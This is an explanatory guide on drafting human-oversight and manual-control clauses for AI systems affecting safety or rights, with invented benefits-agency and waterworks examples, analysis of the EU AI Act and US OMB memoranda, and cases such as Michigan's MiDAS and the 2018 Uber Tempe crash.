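# Human oversight of AI systems that affect safety or rights: what to require and how to write it into a voluntary charter

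## What human oversight and manual control mean

Human oversight of an AI system means that assigned people monitor the system while it is in use and intervene to prevent or reduce harm. Manual control means that people can also stop the system, or take over its task and do it without the AI. Laws and voluntary charters call for one or both where an AI system can injure someone or help decide about someone's rights. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for systems the Act classes as high-risk. In many other places, oversight depends on voluntary commitments. People also use "human oversight" to mean very different things, from a clerk who approves every decision to a regulator who visits once a year, so anyone who drafts a clause needs to know which kind they are asking for.

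Two invented examples help to distinguish the terms. A benefits agency uses a model that scores claims for signs of fraud and flags the suspicious ones. A flag can delay a payment or start an investigation, so the model mainly affects people's rights. At a waterworks, an AI controller sets how much chlorine and other chemicals go into the drinking water. This system affects safety because a wrong dose can make people ill.

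The company that developed the model or the controller is its provider. The agency and the waterworks, which use these systems in their work, are deployers. Both terms come from the AI Act. Baum and Laux (2026) keep them in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a taxonomy of the ways people take part in running AI systems, because they find them useful outside that law too. An overseer is a person whose job is to monitor the system and who has the power to intervene, such as a caseworker at the agency or a shift operator at the waterworks. Affected persons are those whose safety or rights depend on what the system does, whether or not they use it. They include the claimant and everyone in town who drinks tap water.

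### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate effort to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor how the system operates and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. The work is often distributed across an organisation, and it is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

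For oversight to be "deliberate", an agency must give someone the role, train them for it and build it into its procedures. A caseworker who happens to notice an odd flag is not overseeing the model. Oversight is "distributed" because several people usually share the work: an operator checks individual outputs, a specialist handles borderline cases, and developers monitor the system's behaviour over months. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

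Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, referring a case to someone more senior, or having the system retrained. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to change what the system does or the effects of what it does, so watching alone is not enough. They must also know enough about the risk and how to address it, have control over their own actions, and have intentions that fit the role.

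The last part of the definition is the most demanding. If oversight is measured by how much it reduces harm, an organisation can have a named overseer, a dashboard and a signed procedure and still have no effective oversight. This part is also the hardest to apply. Baum and Laux, whose own definition is also based on risk reduction, concede that there is no ground truth for what counts as "safe enough".

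### Before, during or after the decision

With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. Suppose the agency stops a payment only after a caseworker confirms the flag. If the caseworker is off sick, the payment continues. But if the payment stops automatically unless a caseworker cancels the stop within a day, the same absence leaves the claimant without the money. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second gave the machine only a little more authority.

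Each arrangement has drawbacks. Approval before every output is the strongest control but also the slowest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching from outside keeps the speed but depends on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. For the waterworks, approving every small adjustment would defeat the purpose of having a controller. Some actions are too fast even for a person on the loop to correct. In Baum and Laux's example, nobody can correct a self-driving car as it brakes in an emergency, though people can set in advance how readily it brakes.

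Human review is a person's fresh examination of a decision, often after the affected person objects. The reviewer can reverse the decision, but it may already have caused harm. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, though perhaps not before the claimant's rent was due. If a system wrongly passes unsafe water, people may already have drunk it by the time anyone reviews the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) treats oversight during operation as the kind that can matter most, because an operator can still act before the output takes effect. Periodic checks of the system's logs can change how it treats future claimants, but they don't reverse past decisions.

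Baum and Laux go further and reserve "oversight" for the person on the loop. In their view, a clerk whose approval the process requires is part of that process, though the same person may also oversee it. Their warning is sound, because a clerk who clicks "approve" without looking protects nobody. But the label matters little. A caseworker who reads the file and can refuse to confirm a flag does prevent harm, and most people would call that oversight.

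The phrase "human in the loop" needs more care because it has different meanings in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions; and to machine learning, where people's feedback and labels help train a model. A company could therefore truthfully claim a human in the loop because contractors once labelled its data. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that writers now use the phrase to make systems sound safe without explaining what the human does or achieves. A drafter can avoid the problem by stating who must do what before, during or after which decision.

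### Oversight of outputs and supervision of organisations

A person who reviews outputs one at a time will miss some kinds of harm. A caseworker, for example, cannot tell from a single file that the model flags one group of claimants far more often than another. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people halt, change or override single outputs. Overriding an output means rejecting, replacing or reversing it. In the systemic layer, people study the system's behaviour across many cases and have it recalibrated, retrained or redesigned. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual obligations. At the agency, a caseworker might reject a bad flag, an analyst might find the skewed pattern, and a compliance officer might require the provider to retrain the model.

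Auditors and regulators exercise oversight in a much older and wider sense, which *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes as the process of making sure that organisations, technologies and individuals comply with rules and standards. A water regulator that inspects the plant's records each spring may well find that the plant never trained its operators, which no operator on shift would have reported, but it cannot stop a wrong dose as it happens. If a clause requires only "appropriate oversight", a deployer can point to the annual audit and appoint no overseer.

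### Manual control

Manual control is the strongest power an overseer can have because it takes the AI system out of the task, whereas an override changes only one output. It involves stopping the system and carrying on without it, and the second can be harder than the first, depending on the task. If the benefits agency switches off its model, caseworkers can go back to choosing which claims to check, though they will work more slowly and miss some fraud. If the waterworks switches off its controller, the town still needs treated water, so someone has to set the doses. That requires a manual fallback, which is a working way to do the task without the AI, with the necessary staff and equipment.

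Gaube and colleagues rank such a handover as the least demanding way for oversight to work, below spotting the system's errors and below person and machine together outperforming either alone. This is right in that the overseer does not have to judge better than a working system, but a handover is still demanding in practice. In process industries, which include waterworks, automation leaves people two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of these demands, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes people worse at both.

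Taking over manual control requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After monitoring a screen for long enough, an experienced operator performs like an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but an operator who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. The job will also be harder than the one the operator used to do every day, because something has already gone wrong.

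Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have to judge whether the automatic system is doing the job well, even though it was installed because it does the job better than they do.

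She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response was adequate. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Her analysis fits the waterworks closely but the agency less well, because a caseworker has a steady stream of flags to review. Even so, a caseworker who only ever confirms a model's suspicions can lose the ability to assess a claim from scratch.

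### Preventing errors and respecting people

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons policymakers might want a person in an automated process, including slowing it down, saving jobs and having someone to hold liable. Where safety or rights are at stake, the two main purposes are preventing errors and respecting the person the decision is about.

A real case similar to the invented agency shows why the first matters. The unemployment insurance agency in the US state of Michigan used a system called MiDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and charged them. If they failed to answer, it began to take their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found an error rate of 93% in these cases. Where a human reviewer was involved, 44%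 of the fraud findings were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure what reviewers contribute, and 44% is itself a very high error rate. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud finding.

The other purpose is to protect dignity, which does not depend on error rates. Many people feel that a machine's decision on a serious matter treats them as a bundle of data. Crootof and colleagues set out the strong form of the argument, that the mere presence of a human makes the decision more humane. The weaker form is that a human helps by weighing circumstances the data leave out, giving reasons, and letting the person contest the outcome. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called the stark view of automation as an affront to dignity "neo-Luddite". *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), by contrast,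 argues that some governing decisions are legitimate only if a human holds the authority, however well the system performs. The weaker form is more useful for drafting. A claimant gains nothing from a human who rubber-stamps the decision, but a clause can require someone to hear the claimant, give reasons and reconsider the decision.

The two purposes can call for different arrangements. If the agency's model became more accurate than its caseworkers, the agency would want them to overrule it rarely to keep errors down, perhaps only in the kinds of case it handles badly. A claimant under suspicion would still have good reason to want a hearing before someone who can change the result. Rechecking a random sample of flags is a sensible way to estimate how often the model is wrong, but it does not help claimants outside the sample. Appeals help the claimants who make them but miss every mistake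 that nobody contests. The second purpose hardly arises at the waterworks, because residents are not insulted when a machine sets the chlorine dose. They want the dose to be right, and someone competent to take over when it is not.

### From control rooms to charters

Engineers and psychologists who worked on aircraft, nuclear plants and factories studied these questions long before lawyers did. Lawyers took them up in the debate on autonomous weapons, and then as public bodies began to automate decisions about people. Griesel and Matschak (2025) note in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* that the European Commission's 2018 AI strategy did not yet contain the term "human oversight". An expert group set up by the Commission gave a fuller account in its ethics guidelines of April 2019. The group distinguished degrees of oversight and treated oversight as one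 safeguard among several, so that more intensive testing could make up for less supervision. The Commission adopted the guidelines in a white paper in 2020 and proposed the AI Act a year later.

Much of what control-room research had found did not reach policy. In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) examined three EU policy documents of that period and concluded that they did not reflect decades of findings on how poorly people supervise machines. The criticism applies less to the AI Act itself, whose drafters at least named automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

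A charter is a published statement of principles or commitments. Like the 2019 guidelines, it is what lawyers call soft law. Such texts tend to state general principles and, unlike binding rules, are not legally enforceable in themselves. The EU's 2023 declaration on digital rights extends human oversight to all outcomes that affect people's safety and fundamental rights, but Griesel and Matschak classify it as a political commitment without further legal effect. Soft law can still shape later legislation, as Koulu observes, because it supplies early versions of the concepts that legislators use. Until such legislation exists, a claimant whose benefit stops in breach of a charter can complain to the agency or to a newspaper, but needs some other legal ground, such as a contract or an existing statute, to compel anyone to act.

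## Deciding which systems the duty covers

To hold the benefits agency to its charter, a claimant must first show that the charter covers the fraud model. A covered system is one to which a given oversight duty applies. If a clause covers too much, caseworkers will be filling in oversight forms for their spell-checker and will soon stop taking the forms seriously. The agency can leave out the system that stops people's payments if the clause is too narrow.

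### Three ways to draw the line

A drafter can write a general test of effect, under which the duty covers any system whose output can significantly affect someone's safety or rights. This test also covers uses the drafter did not foresee. But the organisation that applies the test to a system is usually the one that would have to carry out the oversight, and two honest agencies could reach different answers about the same model.

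A closed list of uses is more predictable. The EU's AI Act largely takes this approach. Its Annex III names high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it. The Commission reasons that most AI systems in those areas do not need the extra burden.

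Lists can treat similar systems differently, though. Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. Its entry on public benefits has no such exception, so a bank's fraud model can fall outside the list while a nearly identical model at the benefits agency falls inside it. The draft also leaves out tax remission, on the ground that it is not a benefit as such, although a household that wrongly loses it is left with the same shortfall.

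The remaining option is to list uses and presume that any system with a listed use is covered, unless someone explains in writing why it does not meet the general test. Whoever wants the system excluded then has to make the case, and others can check the written explanation. The protection this gives depends on who reads the explanation and whether they can reject it.

### The US federal test

The US government combines a general test with a presumption. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, first did this in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10. The memorandum defined two classes of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect the safety of things such as human life or critical infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" AI served as a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person or entity, for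 example on their civil rights or access to government services.

A year later, OMB's director replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which merged the two classes into one, "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact when an agency relies on its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has legal force or a material or otherwise significant effect on any of six things. These include civil rights, access to critical government services, human health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

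A single class for systems that affect safety or rights is easier to administer, and nobody has to argue about which of the two a medical triage tool affects. But it makes it harder to set different duties for different harms, such as requiring a hearing for claimants but not for water users. Drafters who want that distinction have to write the hearing as something agencies offer "when appropriate", which is how M-25-21 handles appeals.

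The memorandum then lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Among them are:

- safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure
- the use of hazardous chemicals
- movements of robots or vehicles that could seriously injure people
- patient diagnosis and treatment
- forecasts of crime
- pay, promotion and dismissal in federal jobs
- the detection of fraud against government services

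An official who determines that a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overturn that determination at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of each one with its justification.

The phrase "principal basis" is the weak point. Under a footnote in Vought's memorandum, AI used in a decision process in one of the listed categories is not necessarily high-impact if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. The list opens with the same condition. An agency's lawyer could argue that a model which merely informs a caseworker falls outside the list, so no rebuttal is needed. Another passage, which requires written documentation for any use in the listed categories, supports the opposite reading. A charter can avoid the ambiguity by listing the uses without any condition and letting the deployer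 raise the AI's minor role only in the rebuttal.

The definition of "AI" can also exclude systems from the duty. M-25-21 leaves out systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote, and the European Commission notes that the Act does not cover every automated decision-making system. If the benefits agency replaced its model with an automated rule that stopped every payment where two claims share a bank account, neither text would cover the rule, but couples with a joint account would still lose their money. A voluntary charter need not copy this limit and could cover automated systems in general, at least where they decide about rights.

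### Why a human's presence should not exempt a system

The duty should cover a system even if a person checks its outputs. If appointing a reviewer took a system out of scope, the rules about that reviewer's training and powers would no longer apply. The agency could then satisfy the charter with someone who approves every output without checking it. In Michigan, fraud findings were often wrong even where a human reviewer was involved.

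A system usually poses less risk when a competent person does most of the work, and a clause that ignores this will cover tools that hardly matter. The charter can allow for this by considering how much the AI contributes to the decision, which a caseworker's signature does not show.

M-25-21 states that a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Its "principal basis" test partly undoes this, because an agency can always claim that a caseworker's judgement was the principal basis for the decision and the model's score only one input. European data protection law has a similar gap, because its rule on "solely automated" decisions gives deployers a reason to put a person somewhere in the process.

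The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 are firmer, but law firms have summarised them differently. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* stresses that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, adds that human involvement may be relevant to an exemption. Both are accurate, because the draft treats classification and exemption as separate steps.

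The provider first asks whether the system's intended purpose is one of the listed uses. Human review does not affect the answer, because it cannot change what the system is for. The European Commission adds that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also be a reason to classify a system as not high-risk.

The second step is the exemption in Article 6(3). A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system does one of four limited jobs:

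- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- comparing completed decisions with past patterns, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make

The work people do around a system can help to show that the system's own task is minor, but a provider cannot qualify for the exemption just by requiring a human to take part. Systems that profile people cannot qualify either. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as a person's reliability, behaviour or economic situation.

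The Commission's examples show which systems count as high-risk. A system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even though a human case handler then decides, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or refusal. A chatbot that gives the case handler legal answers tailored to one applicant's case is also high-risk, but one that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, can be exempt.

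These examples rightly focus on what the AI contributes. A less convincing example would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler. The Commission's reason is that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But people use summaries to avoid reading the whole file. If a busy case handler reads only the summary and it omits a diagnosis, the tool has in effect decided the case, and the reason for exempting it no longer holds.

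The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The duties for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, because legislators postponed them.

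### The tests applied to the two examples

The US memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a state benefits office or a town waterworks would not have to follow it. Anyone drafting a charter can still borrow its wording. The table shows how the general test, the closed list and the presumption apply to the two invented systems.

| Test | Benefits agency's fraud model | Waterworks' dosing controller |
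|---|---|---|
| General test: the M-25-21 definition of high-impact AI | Probably covered, but the agency can argue that the caseworker decides | Covered |
| Closed list: Annex III as the Commission's draft interprets it | Covered, even if a caseworker decides | Covered only if it is a "safety component" and the waterworks is a designated critical entity |
| Presumption: the M-25-21 list of uses | Presumed covered | Presumed covered |

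Whether the general test covers the fraud model depends on which decision is being considered. The caseworker's own investigation may well be the principal basis for finding that a claimant committed fraud, but the earlier decision to investigate the claimant and hold the payment in the meantime is based on little except the flag. That earlier decision affects claimants first and may leave them unable to pay the rent. A clause with a general test should therefore name decisions to investigate or delay alongside final ones. It could also use a lower threshold, such as whether the output materially influences the decision, the phrase the Commission uses throughout its draft.

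The closed list clearly covers the fraud model, which closely matches one of the Commission's examples. The agency could not use the exemption, because scoring claimants for signs of fraud normally counts as profiling.

The waterworks' dosing controller is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft, an AI system is a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents physical harm. Systems that only optimise cost or performance don't qualify. The dosing controller protects the people who drink the water more than it protects the pipes, and its provider could describe it as a way to save chemicals.

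However, the Commission counts a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as a safety component, and the whole entry is meant to address failures that endanger health on a large scale, such as a wrong chlorine dose. The controller ought to qualify, but a provider could argue otherwise. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so a separate chlorine monitor with an automatic shut-off might weaken the case for covering the controller.

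This entry covers even a clear safety component only if the national government has identified the waterworks as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. Two towns could run the same controller with the same chlorine, and the Annex III duties would apply in only one of them. That difference would look strange in a charter whose signatories promise to protect people's safety. It may be tolerable in a law that tries to limit its burden on business, and product safety law may cover some of the systems this entry leaves out.

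The presumption is the only one of the three that covers both systems without much argument. It works best when backed by a general test for harmful uses that aren't on the list. But anyone who wants a system excluded can still try to rebut the presumption, and the American experience shows how easily a label can change.

### Relabelling as a way out

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days to put minimum safeguards in place for their high-impact AI, including testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals. If a use did not comply by 3 April 2026, the agency had to stop it safely. FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

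The Department of Veterans Affairs carried out the exercise most visibly, filling in all nine compliance fields in its public inventory for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which included tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage, where the requirements did not apply. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements.

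Other agencies' records were less complete. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about appeals. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching.

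The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI-powered records management system. After these changes, the safeguards no longer applied to any of the three.

The new labels may well be correct. An office assistant that drafts emails is hardly a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and three changes are too few to show a pattern of evasion. But a reader of the inventory cannot tell a correct relabelling from an evasive one. The Energy Department did not respond to FedScoop's questions, and the EPA described its review as part of a standard process.

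General-purpose tools make it harder to decide which systems the duty covers. The same assistant can draft an email and rank job applicants, so a single label for the tool will be wrong for one of these uses. The European Commission's draft starts from how the provider presents the product. If a provider markets a system for use across many contexts and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion that appears only in the terms of service is not enough. A deployer that uses an ordinary assistant for a high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties. For a charter that deployers sign, it is simpler to attach the duty to each use and reassess whether it applies whenever the use changes.

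Agencies could also lawfully avoid a safeguard by asking for a waiver, but hardly any did. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 compliance plans, in which no agency confirmed approving a waiver. The following April, FedScoop described just one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its chief AI officer had waived the independent review, although the department had labelled the tool not high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

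The rules help explain why waivers are rare. Under Vought's memorandum, only the chief AI officer can grant one, and each requires a written risk assessment specific to the system, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year. A waiver lifts only the safeguards that the officer specifies. Removing a listed use from the high-impact class lifts all of them. To do that, an appropriate official sends written documentation to the chief AI officer, and OMB can see it on request. The agency has to publish a summary in both cases, but the larger exemption is easier to get.

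M-25-21 also exempts pilot programmes of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them. The safeguards then apply only where practicable. This is reasonable for a six-week test, but a charter that copies the exemption should put an end date on it, because a claimant can lose a payment in a pilot too.

The AI Act also lets the interested party decide first, because the provider judges whether its own system qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption. But the provider must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and enter the system in an EU database, where a deployer can look it up. Authorities can review the provider's judgment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission treats linked components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone, so a provider could not split the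 fraud model into a "sorting" module and a "scoring" module and claim that each was too minor to count.

A voluntary charter cannot impose fines, but it can make relabelling a system as demanding as obtaining a waiver. The benefits agency could promise to treat its fraud model as covered until someone outside the team that runs it accepts a written case for removing it. The agency could also promise to publish that case with the old label, the new label and the date. At the waterworks, the same commitments would stop a manager from reclassifying the controller as "process optimisation" just before an audit.

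## Choosing what the human must be able to do, up to full manual control

A charter's drafters have to decide what overseers must be able to do with each system it covers. Overseers might only need to see what the system is doing, or they might need to run the whole task without it. The table lists six powers, roughly from weakest to strongest, and shows how each would work in the two invented examples.

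| Power | Benefits agency | Waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | The caseworker sees each flag and the reasons for it | The operator sees the dose, the chlorine reading and any alarm |
| Approving before effect | No payment stops until a caseworker confirms the flag | The controller proposes large dose changes and waits for the operator |
| Overriding one output | The caseworker cancels a flag | The operator replaces a dose setting |
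| Suspending the system | A team leader pauses flagging while analysts check the model | The operator pauses automatic changes while an engineer checks a sensor |
| Stopping it in a safe state | The model shuts down and someone deals with the payments it had held | The controller shuts down and the pumps switch to a preset dose |
| Running the task by hand | Caseworkers choose which claims to check | Operators test the water and set the doses |

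An operator can have one of these powers without the others. If the waterworks gives its operators an off switch but no way to correct a single dose, they will probably put up with small errors, because shutting down the controller seems excessive. A clause that requires only "the ability to intervene" lets the deployer provide whichever power is cheapest.

### What each power takes

Most of these powers require that the system can show its state to whoever controls it, and that it accepts and carries out their instructions. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, sets out both conditions and describes controllability as a "technical prerequisite of human oversight".

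The provider has to build displays, logs and alarms to keep overseers informed. Being informed is usually the cheapest power to provide, but it prevents nothing unless someone can act on the information. It fails when the signs of trouble are hidden, late or, as Gaube and colleagues note, scattered across several systems. It also fails when the overseer and the AI rely on the same faulty source. If the chlorine sensor reads too low, the controller will add too much chlorine while the operator's screen shows nothing wrong, so the operator needs a second, independent reading.

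Approval before effect requires that the software cannot act until a person confirms, and that someone decides in advance what happens if nobody answers. The main drawback is the staff time it takes. If the agency's model raised 600 flags a day and each took ten minutes to check, checking them would occupy about 13 caseworkers full-time. With fewer caseworkers, either claimants would wait or the checks would get shorter. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, accepts in a 2025 guide that in many cases it is not possible or desirable for people to intervene in every decision.

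An override works only if the system leaves the correction in place. A controller that recalculates a dose every minute could undo an operator's setting a minute later. The correction also has to reach every place the output went. If an agency has already passed a fraud flag to its debt collectors, deleting the flag from the claimant's file will not stop the collectors' letters. People also sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a high number of overrides is not evidence of good oversight.

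To suspend a system, overseers need a switch that stops new outputs, ideally for one function or one group of cases at a time. The switch is easy to build, but the person who notices a problem may have no authority to use it, or may fear being blamed for the work that piles up during the suspension. The charter should therefore name a role, such as shift operator or team leader, with the authority to suspend the system without asking permission.

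A stop control must work even when the software fails. The ISO/IEC specification describes an "out of control state", in which a system cannot receive or carry out instructions, for example because communication has failed. A stop button on the controller's touchscreen would be useless in that state, so the waterworks needs a separate switch that disconnects the controller from the pumps. The hardware costs money, and each use interrupts the service.

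Staying able to run the task by hand usually costs the most, because the deployer has to keep people and equipment ready that it may hardly ever use. They are easy to cut from the budget, and nobody may notice the loss until the controller fails.

### Whether there is enough time to act

None of these powers helps if the overseer uses it too late. An intervention can prevent the harm only if:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm**

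The time to act starts when the fault begins, which may be well before an alarm sounds. It includes the time the action takes to work, such as the time a valve takes to close.

Suppose the waterworks' controller starts adding far too much chlorine, and the water will take 20 minutes to reach the first homes. An alarm alerts the operator within 2 minutes. The operator needs another 5 minutes to rule out a faulty sensor and find the cause, and 1 minute to correct the dose and close the outlet to the town. In this invented example, the response takes 8 minutes, which leaves 12 to spare.

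A failed alarm can eliminate this margin. If the operator discovers the overdose only on a half-hourly round, noticing it can take 30 minutes and the whole response 36. The operator then acts 16 minutes too late, despite having the same powers as before. Deployers should therefore base the calculation on bad conditions, such as a difficult night shift, rather than average ones.

The same condition applies at the agency, though over days. Suppose a flag stops a payment four days before the claimant's rent is due. The file waits in a queue for three days, the caseworker needs half a day to check it, and releasing the payment takes another day. The money arrives half a day late. Checking the file faster would hardly help, because most of the delay is in the queue.

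Engineers can also lengthen the time until harm, for instance with a larger storage tank or a limit on how fast the controller may change the dose. A charter can require deployers to record all four times for each serious fault and how they measured them. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, covers similar ideas in its clauses on the "reaction timeframe" and the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".

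### Faults that leave no time

Some faults do harm within seconds. Suppose a software error makes the controller pump acid into a tank of hypochlorite, the bleach solution that many waterworks use as a disinfectant. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which could injure a nearby worker within, say, 10 seconds. Even a very quick operator, who noticed the fault in 3 seconds, understood it in 5 more and shut the valve in another 4, would take 12 seconds and be too late to prevent the injury.

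Protection against such failures has to be automatic, as Bainbridge argued. For example, an interlock is a device that can block the acid line whenever it leads to the wrong tank. People decide beforehand what the interlock should block, test it regularly, and judge whether to restart the plant after it trips. AESIA advises that the less a person can oversee an AI system, the more demanding the checks on it should be.

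If the interlock had to wait for a person's approval, the gas would form in the meantime. In a footnote, Vought's US memorandum on high-impact AI gives the example of an AI-enabled safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm, and accepts that requiring a person to approve its activation would not be practicable. Agencies must still decide how to oversee the mechanism and who is accountable for it. The memorandum also allows a waiver if a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights.

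A sensible default for a charter is to require human approval for actions that can hurt someone and to let protective actions go ahead without it. The waterworks' system could then shut off the supply by itself, but only a person could reopen it. The agency's model could clear a payment by itself but would need a person's approval to stop one.

This default has limits because automatic protection also makes mistakes. A shut-off that trips on a faulty reading can leave a hospital without water, and staff who have seen several false trips may quietly disconnect it. Deployers need to count the false trips as well as the faults the shut-off catches.

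### A failed handover

Concern about false alarms also shaped the design of a test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's automated driving system was in control, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

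- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The radar detected her, but the system classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 1.5 seconds:** The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change wiped the record of her movement, so the system could not predict her path correctly.
- **1.2 seconds:** The system determined that a collision was imminent and, as designed, suppressed braking for one second.
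- **0.2 seconds:** An alert sounded.
- **0.02 seconds:** The operator began to steer.

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake or swerve violently for a hazard that wasn't there. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but she received no alert when the delay began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and the NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection.

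The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and faulted Uber for failing to guard against it. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the videos of the remaining one.

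About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. She could manage a handover with a few seconds' warning, but the alert before the crash gave her a fifth of a second, which is too little for anyone. The design therefore relied on her to notice the danger herself long before the alert.

On paper, the operator had full manual control, so a charter clause requiring that "a human can take over at any time" would have made no difference. A requirement to calculate the response times might have helped, because it would have shown how much the design depended on someone watching the road constantly. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available again.

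### Why stopping is not always safe

Even a stop control that works can cause harm. Under the ISO/IEC specification, a safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and an uncertain state counts as unsafe. This standard is hard to meet at a waterworks. If the chlorine pumps stop along with the controller, undisinfected water flows to the town. If the operator also closes the outlet, homes and fire hydrants eventually run dry. The pumps could keep running at the last dose, but this doesn't help if that dose was the problem. A better choice may be a moderate fixed dose, worked out in advance, that keeps the water acceptable for an hour or two while operators test it by hand.

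To reach a safe state, the agency has to stop the model from flagging claims and either release the payments already held or give each one a deadline for review. Otherwise those payments stay held after the model stops, and there may no longer be anyone working on the files.

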